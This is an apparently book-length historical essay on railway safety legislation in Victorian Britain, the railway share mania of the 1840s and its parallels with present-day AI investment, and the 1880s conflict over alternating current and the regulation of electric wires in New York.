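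The Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which ran both trains, used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles and had no brake that met the Board's conditions, as the minister confirmed in Hansard. The company was particularly backward, but others also lagged. Six days after the crash, Channing told the Commons that 18 per cent of English rolling stock had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had one that fell short of the Board's conditions. According to Hansard, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, accepted the figures and said he would consider a Bill that session if Hutchinson's findings pointed to the brake.

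Hicks Beach's first Bill met so much opposition that he withdrew it and introduced a narrower one. The new Bill became law as the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* on 30 August, 79 days after the disaster. The Board could now order any company to adopt the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes on its passenger lines by a set date.

Political scientists call a disaster like this a focusing event, an event that pushes a known problem to the top of the political agenda. Engineers learned very little from Armagh, since inspectors had been recommending automatic brakes for twelve years. A large number of deaths was not enough by itself either, as a crash at Penistone in 1884 had killed twenty-four people without leading to such a law. After Armagh, the official report identified a missing device, a minister had already said what he would do if the report found one, and most large companies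 had less to lose because they had already installed much of the equipment.

### How long was the delay?

The table measures the lag from the Board's first known recommendation to the 1889 Act, for lines that were already open.

| Device | Early evidence that it worked | Board's recommendation | Power to compel existing lines | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block signalling | Trial in 1840 | Circular by July 1869 | 1889 | About 20 years |
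| Interlocking | In use on new lines in the 1860s | First rules in 1860 | 1889 | About 29 years |
| Automatic continuous brakes | Several designs by the late 1870s | Circular of August 1877 | 1889 | 12 years |

A trial on one short line did not prove that block signalling would suit a national network, so counting the delay from Cooke's pamphlet, which gives 47 years, would overstate it. By the early 1870s, companies had used the system on a large scale. In *Railway accidents resolution*, an 1873 debate in Hansard, the Conservative MP Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson compared two groups of companies. Five companies, four of them in the south of England, used the block system on about three-quarters of their 1,603 miles and had 3 collisions in 1870. Six others, mostly in the north, used it on about a tenth of some 6,200 miles and had 62, roughly five times as many per mile of line. The northern lines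 may also have carried more traffic, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the block system, but inspectors who examined accidents one by one blamed its absence for 43 that year.

The lag for interlocking may be too long, because the rules of 1860 were basic and equipment for large junctions took time to develop. The lag for brakes is more certain, because the Board had defined what it wanted and several designs came close. All three lags leave out a short further delay, because the 1889 Act gave the Board power to issue orders and companies then had time to comply.

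The law also lagged behind what most companies did. By the end of 1885, railway companies used the block system on 9,583 of 10,479 miles of double track. One passenger died for every 5.5 million carried in 1874, compared with one for every 116 million in 1885, although 1885 was an exceptionally good year. By then, the lack of a law made little difference to passengers on well-run main lines.

### Who would be to blame?

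Politicians most often justified waiting by arguing that government control would make companies less careful. In 1877, according to Hansard, Viscount Bury asked the Lords to resolve that interference "tends rather to increase than diminish the danger of accident by dividing responsibility". If an official chose a brake and it failed, the company could say it had obeyed orders. Samuel Laing, a railway director, told a parliamentary committee that he would be very glad to let the Board decide such matters, because he would then feel free of responsibility.

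Joseph Chamberlain, as President of the Board of Trade, used the same argument after the Tay Bridge fell in December 1879 while a train carrying 75 people was crossing it. Warburton quotes him as warning that government approval of bridge designs would replace the engineer's real responsibility with "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office".

The argument about divided responsibility was more than a company excuse, since even Captain Tyler, who spent years urging companies to adopt the block system, thought dual management would make railways less efficient. But the Board of Trade already divided responsibility whenever a new line opened. James Allport, manager of the Midland Railway, testified in 1870 that his company had resisted installing interlocking until the Board refused to let it open a line without interlocking. Selwin-Ibbetson asked why passengers on older lines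 deserved less protection, and nobody in the debate gave a good answer based on responsibility alone.

The people who made the decisions were also rarely held responsible. Channing pointed out in 1886 that inquest juries had repeatedly found exhausted signalmen and drivers guilty of manslaughter, and asked when a director had ever stood trial. Chamberlain apparently came to find the argument less decisive, since in 1884 he introduced a Bill that would have given the Board wider powers. The 1889 Act then reduced the difficulty by setting five conditions for brakes instead of choosing a design. Hansard records Lord Balfour telling the Lords that companies could use any brake that met all five.

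### Directors, costs and doubts about brakes

Railway directors took part in both the debates and the committees. Some wanted the Board to press slower companies harder, but directors generally opposed compulsion and asked Parliament to trust them instead.

In 1873 a Lords committee considered a Bill to require block signalling and interlocking. Witnesses told it that twelve companies were already installing them, and it recommended waiting to see whether the companies kept their "large promises". Chichester Fortescue, then President of the Board of Trade, agreed and told the Commons that nothing had been lost by avoiding compulsion. Four years later, before deciding on a law, the government again asked companies what they would do voluntarily, according to Hansard.

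These are fairly direct records of ministers postponing a known remedy because they expected companies to install ordinary equipment. Companies that promised this were promising much less than a transformed world. Most kept their promise to install block signalling, but that did little for passengers of the companies that never made the promise or were slow to keep it.

Cost was the main reason those companies gave each other. Some directors told Selwin-Ibbetson privately that they had argued for the block system but their boards had overruled them because of the expense. His figures suggest the expense was bearable. For the Great Northern Railway in England, he put the annual cost of completing and running the system at £19,924, while the company had paid £24,190 in accident compensation in 1871. On the Midland, the system would have cost £12,180 a year more than the company's compensation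 bill. Both comparisons assume the block system would have prevented every claim, which it could not have done, but they also leave out the cost of damage to engines and carriages.

The problem was more serious for smaller companies. A. J. Mundella, who ran the Board in 1886, told the Commons that most of the lines still without the block system were very poor and would struggle to raise the money. The 1889 Act allowed companies to borrow beyond their normal limits to pay for the work. Parliament could have allowed this earlier, so poverty is a better explanation for some companies' delay than for the delay in passing the law.

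Doubts about technology mattered mainly for brakes. In 1879 one director counted forty or fifty competing designs, though another had heard of only eight. Even the leading designs sometimes failed, and Parliament had already made an embarrassing mistake with an 1868 Act that required a means of communication between passengers and crew. The Board approved a device and then changed its mind, which left the Act without effect.

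Some of the doubts outlasted the evidence for them. Richard Moon, chairman of the London and North Western Railway, said that no man in his senses would risk his trains with a self-acting brake, and his company went on fitting hundreds of brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. William Baxter, the MP who reported this in 1879, blamed the "jealousy of experts", since some railway engineers had invented brakes or had friends who had. Baxter also cited official reports on 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876, 952 of which might have been prevented or lessened by efficient brakes. Technical doubt is a reasonable explanation for the delay until about 1877 but a poor one for the next twelve years. It was never a strong argument against the block system, which inspectors and many managers already endorsed by 1873.

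### The workers the law left out

Far more railway workers died than passengers. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 lists 142 workers and 27 passengers killed. Mundella told the Commons in 1886 that 6,584 workers had died over the previous eleven years. Many died while coupling wagons, which required them to stand between the buffers, where a moving wagon could crush them.

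Inventors had offered safer couplings, and railway workers had raised £500 among themselves as a prize for the best one. Channing said one satisfactory type cost about £1 per wagon. He contrasted this with the £3 10s that companies would spend on alarms to reassure first-class passengers about murderers they might meet once in twenty years.

Hicks Beach put a coupling clause into his first Bill of 1889 and then promised to remove it after "very large and persistent opposition", as Hansard records. Walter McLaren, MP for the railway town of Crewe, blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. This is the clearest evidence in this history that an interest group changed the law. The opposition succeeded within weeks of a disaster that had made safety on passenger trains almost impossible to oppose. Parliament did not give the Board power to make rules about dangers to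 railway workers until 1900.

American companies had installed continuous brakes on passenger trains faster than British companies had. Baxter said in 1879 that about three-quarters of American passenger vehicles had them, without any national law requiring it. He thought this was partly because most American lines had no fences, and added that crews refused to work on trains without good brakes.

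On freight trains, however, brakemen climbed along the roofs of moving cars to turn hand brakes and stepped between the cars to couple them. Several states had passed coupling laws by 1886, and in March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act. The Act gave railways until 1898 to fit automatic couplers and to put power brakes on enough cars for the driver to control the train without brakemen. Eli Janney had patented a successful automatic coupler in 1873, but cars from different companies had to couple with each other, and the industry agreed on a standard type only in 1887. Measured from that agreement, the lag before the federal law was about six years.

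Railways inspired awe in both countries, but in each, passengers got effective brakes before freight workers did. Passengers could claim compensation and attract newspaper coverage. British workers had little right to compensation before 1880, and their deaths drew less coverage because they usually died one at a time.

### Did pride in the railways delay the law?

Admiration for railways was common in the debates, but reformers expressed it as often as their opponents did. Baxter said he was "filled with admiration" at how companies ran so many fast trains, and then asked Parliament to make them fit better brakes. Chamberlain came closest to using pride as a reason for waiting when he warned, in discussing the Tay Bridge, that official control would hold back "the enterprise which has done so much for this country". But he was making an argument about responsibility, and he could have made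 it without appealing to gratitude.

Opponents of compulsion relied more on statistics. Fortescue calculated in 1873 that one passenger had died for every 19 million journeys in the previous year, and another MP said that more people died on London's streets in a year than on the railways in five. These were reasonable points about average safety and did not depend on awe, but they did not rebut Selwin-Ibbetson's argument that many of the remaining deaths were easy to prevent.

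The timing also counts against awe as the main cause. Parliament created inspectors and gave the Board power over new lines within twelve years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester, while railways were still a marvel. It hesitated longest in the 1870s and 1880s, when railways were part of everyday life. By then MPs seemed more bored than awed. One speaker in the 1873 debate said it was about to end because too few members were present. Hansard records that on 2 August 1889, seven weeks after Armagh, someone interrupted the debate on the new Bill to check whether forty members were in the chamber, and there were just enough to continue.

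Early enthusiasm could still have contributed indirectly. The share boom of the 1840s helped pay for a lot of track before the Board had any rules on block signalling or interlocking. By the end of 1871 Britain and Ireland had about 15,400 miles of railway, and the Board could not compel changes on lines it had already approved. If investors had built more slowly, more of those lines would have opened under the stricter rules. The line at Armagh opened in August 1864, before the Board required the block system on new railways, and still did not have it twenty-five years later.

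## Did railway enthusiasm mislead investors?

Many investors lost money in the boom that financed much of Britain's early railway track. Historians disagree about whether these investors deluded themselves or made a reasonable bet that failed. Their losses do not settle the question, and neither does the later importance of railways, because people can overpay for shares in a technology that proves important.

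### The mania of the 1840s

A railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year is a good guide to how eagerly promoters were launching new lines. The mileage figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

| Year | Miles authorised | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | Share prices begin to rise |
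| 1844 | 805 | Interest rates are low and railway profits are growing |
| 1845 | 2,700 | Share prices peak in August |
| 1846 | 4,538 | Parliament considers the schemes launched in late 1845 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | Spending on construction peaks; a financial crisis follows in the autumn |
| 1850 | 8 | Authorisations reach their lowest point, shortly after share prices do |

Railway spending lagged behind share subscriptions because investors paid in stages. Someone who subscribed for a £50 share might put down £2, and the directors then called for the rest in instalments as building went on. In 1847 railway investment reached about £44 million, more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces and not far below the government's total budget of about £50 million. Nearly all of it came from private individuals, most of them new to shares.

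Charlotte Brontë owned £50 shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had once risen to £120 and stood at £20 at the end of 1849. Charles Darwin's shares in the London and North Western were then down about 55 per cent from their peak.

Many people blamed George Hudson, the "railway king", who ran several of the largest companies. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) describes how Hudson paid existing shareholders their dividends out of newly raised capital. Odlyzko regards Hudson as partly a scapegoat. Construction cost about 50 per cent more than planned and revenues were 30 to 40 per cent below forecast, which would have hurt shareholders even if every chairman had been honest.

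### How the traffic takers made their forecasts

Those forecasts came from specialists called traffic takers, whom promoters hired to convince Parliament that people would use a proposed line. The traffic takers posted observers beside the existing roads day and night for two weeks to count stage-coaches. They estimated the number of passengers, doubled it, and assumed each would pay two old pence a mile. For goods, they generally counted only what already travelled the route by road, with no increase.

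The assumption that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches dated from hearings on the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832. By then the Liverpool and Manchester Railway was carrying nearly three times as many people as the coaches had, but the London company cautiously claimed only twice as many. Parliament accepted the figure, and later promoters copied it.

In the 1830s the forecasting method worked very well, partly by luck. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow line, passenger numbers in early 1843 were 50 per cent above the forecast made in 1838, but passengers paid about 35 per cent less per mile than expected and their trips were 20 per cent shorter. These errors offset each other, and by 1844–45 passenger revenue almost exactly matched the forecast.

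In the next boom, promoters planned many lines close together, and the method stopped working. Suppose one company planned a railway along the middle of a long coach route, two others planned lines at either end, and a fourth planned a different path for the whole distance. Each company's traffic taker could count the same coach passenger as a customer. Members of Parliament sometimes asked whether a forecast allowed for rival schemes, and were usually told that it did not.

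Odlyzko shows how an investor could have caught the error. The government taxed stage-coaches by capacity, which let the statistician George Porter publish an estimate of all coach travel in England and Wales. Applying the traffic takers' own rules to Porter's estimate gives an upper limit for the whole railway industry.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Coach travel in 1834 | 358 million passenger-miles |
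| Doubled for railways | 717 million passenger-miles |
| At two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound | About £6 million a year |
| With goods added, in the same proportion as in 1845 | About £9 million a year |

The railway industry's revenue was £6 million in 1845. The forecasts for individual lines, added together, implied annual revenue of at least £24 million by about 1850. Investors hoped for dividends of around 10 per cent, which would have required £30 million to £60 million.

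Odlyzko acknowledges a flaw in this calculation. In 1851 the railways took £14.4 million, far more than the supposed limit, because the economy kept growing and the method assumed it would not. An investor who did the arithmetic in 1846 would have been right to distrust the forecasts but would have badly underestimated the railways. One who expected growth could have rejected the calculation for a good reason and still lost money. The calculation was therefore a strong reason to investigate further, but it did not prove that a crash was certain.

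### Why investors ignored the warnings

Investors had heard warnings before that turned out to be wrong. Odlyzko's *This time is different*, also from 2010, describes an earlier railway mania that peaked in 1836, when investors committed more than 8 per cent of Britain's annual output to new lines. The lines cost about twice as much to build as planned. Sceptics had good reason to object, since only a couple of railways had succeeded by then. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it absurd to suppose that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could be profitable.

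For years, share prices seemed to support the sceptics. An investor who had paid £10 towards a London and Southampton share by June 1835 could have sold it for only £5.50. But one who kept paying the instalments the company called for, and bought the new shares it offered, would have put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172. Both of the railways Mill had doubted were doing well in 1845. When *The Times* attacked the new schemes that autumn, one observer replied that the older companies were "triumphant successes".

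That experience gave investors reason to discount a critic who said only that prices had risen too fast, but it was a poor guide to whether a second or third line between the same towns would be profitable.

Publicity also misled investors, because railway supporters constantly repeated that traffic had exceeded "the most sanguine expectations". This was true of passenger numbers but, for most of the period, not of revenue. The claim led investors to treat the traffic takers' estimates as a cautious minimum. The lines authorised in 1845 were officially forecast to make a profit of £2.85 million on £40.9 million of capital, or 7 per cent, but shareholders persuaded themselves that they would get more. This is good evidence of hype, because their hopes exceeded even the figures that promoters had presented to Parliament.

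The best-known critics may have added to investors' enthusiasm. *The Times* and *The Economist* warned that railway building would drain money from the rest of the economy, but they did not deny that the finished lines would be profitable. James Morrison, an MP and one of the richest people in the world, had argued since the 1830s that railways would become monopolies and earn far too much. Anyone thinking of buying shares could take that as a reason to buy. Criticism like this, which accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings, is now called "criti-hype".

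Odlyzko concludes that these warnings were "likely even counterproductive". He infers this from what the critics wrote, and letters from investors who bought shares after reading the warnings would strengthen the inference. The science writer Dionysius Lardner did publish a widely read survey that exposed the weakness in the revenue forecasts. But it appeared in October 1846, after Parliament had authorised about 8,000 miles of railway in three years, and investors went on paying for construction.

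### Were the share prices irrational?

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, disputes the idea that investors were collectively deluded. Economists often reserve the word "bubble" for prices above what an asset's expected earnings justify, so a rise followed by a crash is not enough to show there was one. Campbell tested for such overpricing by comparing railway shares with shares in the twenty largest non-railway companies, including banks, insurers, canals and docks.

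For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, Campbell ran a regression, a calculation that estimates how several factors together account for differences in price. On average it covered about forty companies. In its simplest form, it was:

price ÷ par = a + b × (dividend ÷ par) + c × railway + d × beta + e × size

Par is the amount shareholders had paid in for each share. Beta measures how strongly a share moved with the wider market, and size is the company's total market value. "Railway" equals 1 for a railway and 0 otherwise, so c is how much more people paid for a railway share than for another share with a similar dividend, risk and size.

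When Campbell considered only current dividends, railway shares looked overpriced in 31 weeks, or in 110 weeks in a second version of the test, based on dividend yields. When Campbell added the changes in dividends over the following two years, the shares no longer looked overpriced in any week. Railway dividends rose from an average of 4.3 per cent of par in early 1843 to 7.2 per cent in July 1847, almost two years after share prices peaked. Investors who paid high prices in 1845 seem to have foreseen the increase.

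Campbell's calculation used the actual later dividends, but investors in 1845 could not have known what railways would pay in 1847. The calculation shows that prices were consistent with good short-term foresight, though investors might instead have been carried away by excitement and happened to be right for two years.

Two years is also a short period over which to judge a railway investment. By the end of 1850 dividends had fallen to 2.9 per cent. When Campbell included five years of later dividends, the analysis again found between 9 and 17 weeks of overpricing. Campbell takes this as a sign that investors had predicted the near future but missed the later decline. Even counting dividends, someone who held the established railways from 1843 to 1850 gained only about 6 per cent in total, compared with about 51 per cent for the other companies.

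The choice of companies matters more. Campbell included only railways that were already operating in 1843, along with the companies they merged into, because unbuilt lines paid no dividends to analyse. Odlyzko's case is mainly about the thousands of miles of new line that investors were paying to build. The two findings are compatible, since buyers could have priced shares in working railways sensibly while subscribers to new ones relied on forecasts that could not all come true. The two groups were not entirely separate, because established companies often bought or leased new lines and their shareholders suffered as a result.

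Campbell's evidence makes it hard to believe that the whole market was irrational, but it does not address the double counting. "Hallucination" seems too strong a word for investors who trusted a method with an excellent record and failed to notice that conditions had changed, but enthusiasm had given them little reason to check.

### Did Parliament restrain the boom?

In 1844 William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, took a Railways Act through Parliament. It allowed the government, after twenty-one years, to lower the charges of new lines earning 10 per cent or more, or to buy new lines outright. Such distant powers were unlikely to deter investors who hoped to sell within months. Some readers of the Act may even have taken the 10 per cent threshold as a sign that such profits were normal.

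The Board of Trade also tried to sort good schemes from bad through a board under Lord Dalhousie, which examined proposals and advised Parliament from mid-1844 to mid-1845. It had little effect, for reasons historians still debate, and Parliament had to deal with the much larger batch of 1846 without the board's advice.

The economic historian Mark Casson argues that a stronger board could have prevented much waste. He designed an alternative network that would have served Britain as well in 1914 with 13,000 miles of line instead of about 20,000. Odlyzko replies in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (2016) that officials would probably have planned badly too, because they shared the public's mistaken belief that railways would earn most of their money by connecting big cities directly. Short local trips mattered more. Sir Robert Peel, prime minister during the early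 mania, strongly favoured direct lines, and the engineer John Hawkshaw said in 1852 that government planners would have laid down "rigid unbending straight lines". Neither side can prove what a different board would have done, but Peel's enthusiasm is a good reason to doubt that officials judged railways more soberly than the public did.

Parliament had one check on the forecasts but gave it up during the boom, when it was most needed. Since the 1830s, its committees had been required to report on whether each line's revenue would cover its running costs and leave a profit. In late 1845, promoters announced around 1,500 new railways. Fewer than half reached Parliament in 1846, but they still more than doubled the previous year's workload, which members had already found intolerable. A Commons committee complained that inquiries into traffic and profit took too much time for "little public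 benefit" and recommended making these reports optional. The House agreed, and by 1847 the traffic takers had almost disappeared from the hearings.

Parliament's check on railway profits had been weak, because committees looked at lines one at a time. But investors regarded parliamentary approval as an impartial judgement on a scheme, and they continued to do so after Parliament stopped routinely asking about profits. The boom clearly weakened public scrutiny by overwhelming the people responsible, who had reason to reduce their workload whether or not they were in awe of railways. The change affected investor protection but not safety, since inspectors could still delay the opening of a dangerous new line.

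### Which technologies produce bubbles?

The historians William Quinn and John Turner compare a bubble to a fire in *Boom and Bust* (2020). A bubble needs assets that people can trade easily, plenty of money or credit, and speculators. A new technology or a government policy can provide the spark. Railway shares suited speculators because a small deposit bought a claim on a much larger investment. On this account, excitement about a technology can start a bubble but cannot sustain one without the right financial conditions.

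In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch examined 58 cases, from electric lighting, which had its own British share boom in 1882, to the dot-com companies of the 1990s. They looked at four factors:

- uncertainty about the innovation's prospects
- "pure plays", meaning companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it
- inexperienced investors
- persuasive stories about its commercial future

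Aeroplanes and broadcast radio produced bubbles, while lasers and FM radio did not, although both became large businesses. The laser was surely as marvellous as the radio set, so wonder alone does not seem to be enough to cause a bubble. But the two researchers rated these factors knowing how each case had ended, and a persuasive explanation for a boom is easier to find after it has collapsed.

Many famous innovations have led to bubbles. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a study of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, 37 of which led to bubbles. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes a larger study by William Gildea, covering nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. The study found about 200 "buildout booms", or booms in technologies that needed large-scale physical construction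 or equipment. Three in four ended in a bust, including the booms in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak.

Such counts depend heavily on when the study period ends. Railway shares crashed after 1836, and a study covering only the next three years would record a failure, but investors who held on until 1844 did well. A bust is also weak evidence about whether a technology was useful, because a technology can enrich a country even when its investors earn disappointing returns. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers.

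### How AI investment compares

AI investment is comparable in size to railway investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice that in 2026. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) cites a Brookings Institution projection that AI construction will take up a larger share of the American economy than the railroad boom did. That boom, which the historian Ahamed (2026) calls "the parallel that keeps me up at night", ended in 1873, when the failure of Jay Cooke's bank led to more than a hundred railroad bankruptcies and a five-year depression.

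Wachter and Wachter start from spending on AI and work out how much productivity would have to grow to justify it. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in proportion. The same reasoning applied to Britain in 1846 would have implied railway revenues of £30 million or more. Heavy investment indicates the returns investors expect, or at least need, but the railway case shows that actual returns can fall far short.

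Current demand looks healthier for AI. Warren and Gildea note that earlier booms often collapsed because companies built ahead of paying customers, and they estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. Some of it may also be less reliable than revenue from train fares. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* describes deals in which the chipmaker Nvidia invested in OpenAI while agreeing to supply its data centres, so part of Nvidia's income could ultimately be its own money.

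Quinn told Harford that a bubble tends to do limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they largely did in the 1840s. Warren and Gildea find that outside money, much of it debt, is funding AI construction, which makes 1873 the more worrying precedent.

Companies can overbuild even when each of them has reasonable beliefs. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI companies as competitors for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, each company has reason to spend heavily for a chance of winning, and together they spend more than the technology's benefits to society justify. The railway promoters of 1845 were in a similar position when several of them planned lines for the same passengers. Each forecast could look reasonable to the company that made it, even though the forecasts could not all come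 true.

Odlyzko is unimpressed by analogies between railways and AI, and told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were meant to do. An investor in 1845 could also start estimating demand from a count of coaches. AI companies have sales figures, but much of their spending is for work that no machine has done before, and investors have no equivalent of Porter's coach statistics to help them estimate the most that customers will buy.

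## How did wonder and fear shape the rules for electricity?

Electric light reached city streets around 1880. It drew crowds and speculators and killed people, as the railways had. Some of its promoters, unlike those of the railways, also told the public that a competitor's version was deadly.

### Light as a show

The first electric street lights were arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods and makes their tips glow brightly. The Brush Electric Company used them to light Madison Square Park and Broadway in 1880, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. One arc lamp could replace four or five gas lamps, and shopkeepers liked having their windows visible all night. Some people hated the glare. A 2013 Marginalian article on Ernest Freeberg's history *The Age of Edison* describes women sheltering from it under umbrellas and a witness who thought people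 looked "like so many ghosts flitting about".

Thomas Edison's incandescent bulb gave a softer light and suited indoor use, but few people could afford it. Garde writes in *Dazzling luxury* that electric light in the 1880s was mostly for wealthy districts and elite entertainment, and that theatres used it for special effects. David Nye, in *Electrifying America* (1990), found that many Americans knew electric light as a public spectacle long before they had it at home. Carolyn Marvin's *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988) describes writers of the period who expected to see messages projected onto the clouds.

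The grandest display was the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where 8,000 arc lamps and 130,000 bulbs lit the white buildings. Some visitors cried, according to World's Fair Chicago 1893's *A Nightly Scene of Fairy-Like Loveliness* (2026). About 27 million people attended, and many of them may have been encountering electric power for the first time, as BackStory's *Shock of the New* points out. Most of the bulbs ran on George Westinghouse's alternating current, which Edison had called unfit for public use in a magazine less than four years earlier.

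### What made the wires dangerous

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire, or through a body. Power equals voltage multiplied by current, but the energy a wire loses as heat rises with the square of the current. A company that sends the same power at ten times the voltage needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy in the same wire. It can also use thinner wire, which saves copper.

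Arc lighting put the public at risk partly because copper was expensive. In his November 1889 article *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison explained that companies usually strung forty arc lamps on one circuit. Each lamp needed 50 volts, so the wire carried 2,000. Four circuits of ten lamps would need only 500 volts each, but Edison estimated that the copper would weigh about two and a half times as much.

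Edison's system used direct current, which flows one way, at no more than 220 volts. The low voltage limited each power station to a small district. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, which allows a transformer to raise its voltage for transmission and lower it near the customer. Westinghouse's company opened its first commercial system in Buffalo in November 1886, with at least 1,000 volts in the street and far less indoors.

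High voltage was less dangerous while the insulation was sound, but the insulation decayed in the weather. Lighting wires also ran among hundreds of telegraph and telephone wires, which were normally harmless but became dangerous if they touched a damaged lighting wire. In November 1889 a fallen telephone wire on Fourth Avenue killed a horse and severely shocked its driver and a police sergeant, according to the Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires*.

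Nobody kept reliable figures on the deaths. The Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, put them at two or three men a week in October 1889. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, collected reports of such accidents. His *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* lists 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought the list covered little more than half the real total, but even doubling the 1888 figure gives fewer than two deaths a week.

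Brown blamed alternating current for the increase. A more detailed list in the same letter, mostly covering the summer and autumn of 1889, attributes only 10 of 18 deaths to it. Most of the others involved arc-light circuits using pulsating direct current. At least five of the dead were members of the public, including a child in Kansas who touched a dangling wire. The list supports a warning about high voltage and bad wiring much better than one about a particular kind of current.

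### The campaign against alternating current

Brown had begun attacking alternating current in a letter to the *New York Evening Post* in June 1888. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) describes what he did next, using Edison's laboratory and with help from its electrical engineer, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July 1888 Brown gave a demonstration at Columbia College, where a large dog survived direct current at up to 1,000 volts and then died from alternating current at about 330. This was a poor comparison because the dog had already received several shocks. In December, Brown killed calves and a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory.

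New York had recently replaced hanging with electrocution, but the law did not specify alternating or direct current. After the animal tests, a committee of the Medico-Legal Society recommended alternating current. The committee's chairman had assisted Brown at Columbia. Brown then won the job of supplying the equipment. He obtained Westinghouse generators with help from Thomson-Houston, another Westinghouse rival. In a circular letter, Brown called alternating current the "executioner's current". The state used one of the generators in August 1890 to execute William Kemmler, who survived the first shock.

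In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published forty-five letters to and from Brown that exposed the companies' involvement. Brown offered a $500 reward for information about whoever had stolen papers from his desk, which suggests the letters were genuine. In one, an officer of the Edison Electric Light Company asked Brown to send his literature to legislators in Missouri. The company had a commercial motive. In December 1888 Westinghouse claimed to have taken orders for 48,000 lights in one month, while the Edison company had reported 44,000 for a whole year.

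On 11 October 1889, a lighting current killed John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, while he was working among wires near City Hall. His body hung above the lunchtime crowds for more than an hour, giving off flames and sparks. Three days later, in telegrams preserved in Edison's *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to North American Review*, the editor of the *North American Review* asked Edison for an article on avoiding the danger. The editor wanted it by Thursday because after that "the public will probably have forgotten too much" for even Edison's words to have their full effect.

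In the article, Edison said that direct current below 200 volts was harmless but that alternating current at the voltages normally used for lighting killed instantly. He wanted to ban alternating current. He also opposed burying high-voltage wires, arguing that moisture and gas would ruin their insulation and that their current would spread through neighbouring wires into houses and shops. He wanted the authorities to limit direct current to 600 or 700 volts and to appoint inspectors, as the city already did for steam boilers.

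Westinghouse replied in the December issue, and *The New York Times* reviewed the two articles together, according to The Westinghouse Legacy's *Electric Lighting Can Be Made Safe*. The main argument from Westinghouse's side since 1888 had been that a transformer reduced alternating current to a safe voltage before it entered a house, whereas current from a high-voltage direct system entered directly.

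Edison was partly right about the danger of alternating current. At the same voltage, the kind power companies use is more dangerous to the heart than direct current, and it can stop a person from letting go of a wire. A faulty transformer could also send the street voltage into a home. The inventor Elihu Thomson advised against alternating current until he had a device to protect against this fault, and his company began selling alternating-current systems only in 1887. But Edison compared his own low-voltage system with other people's high-voltage ones. Proper insulation and protected transformers reduced the danger without a ban. Edison was also wrong to think that underground high-voltage cables could not last. In the early 1890s Sebastian de Ferranti began supplying London through 10,000-volt cables, and some remained in use for decades.

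Edison's sincerity is harder to judge. He wrote that he had protested when his company bought patents for an alternating system, and that it would never offer the system to the public with his consent. Yet his *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Edison General Electric Co*, dated 30 October 1889, advised the company that it needed an alternating system as close as possible to Westinghouse's. Edison may still have believed the current was dangerous, but the advice contradicts what he told the magazine's readers. His commercial interest did not make the warning false, but it was a reason to check it, as it is when an AI company warns about a rival's product.

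The campaign had some influence on officials. According to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*, the president of the Board of Health accepted Edison's remedy of limits and inspections within a week of Feeks's death. Brown tried and failed to have high-voltage alternating current outlawed in New York. A Virginia bill to restrict it also failed, after opponents told legislators that only two of the state's fourteen electrified cities and towns used Edison's system. Fear led New York to adopt electrocution as its method of execution, but it did not stop Westinghouse's business.

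### New York's law came before its famous deaths

New York had ordered its wires underground five years before Feeks died. The table follows presiding judge Van Brunt's account in the 1889 appeal *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*.

| Date | What officials did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1884 | The state legislature ordered wires in its largest cities underground by November 1885 | Everyone came to accept that companies could not comply in time |
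| 1885 | A new law created a commission to approve or design underground conduits, called subways | The city built some, but not enough |
| 1887 | The Board of Electrical Control took over and could order wires removed at 90 days' notice where conduits were ready | Two large arc-light companies still had no suitable conduits in 1889 |
| 9–12 October 1889 | The Board told companies to switch off overhead lighting wires until its expert had passed them, and the mayor ordered badly insulated ones removed | Companies won an injunction that stopped most of the removals |
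| Later in 1889 | The appeal court lifted the injunction | The city resumed cutting down dangerous wires |

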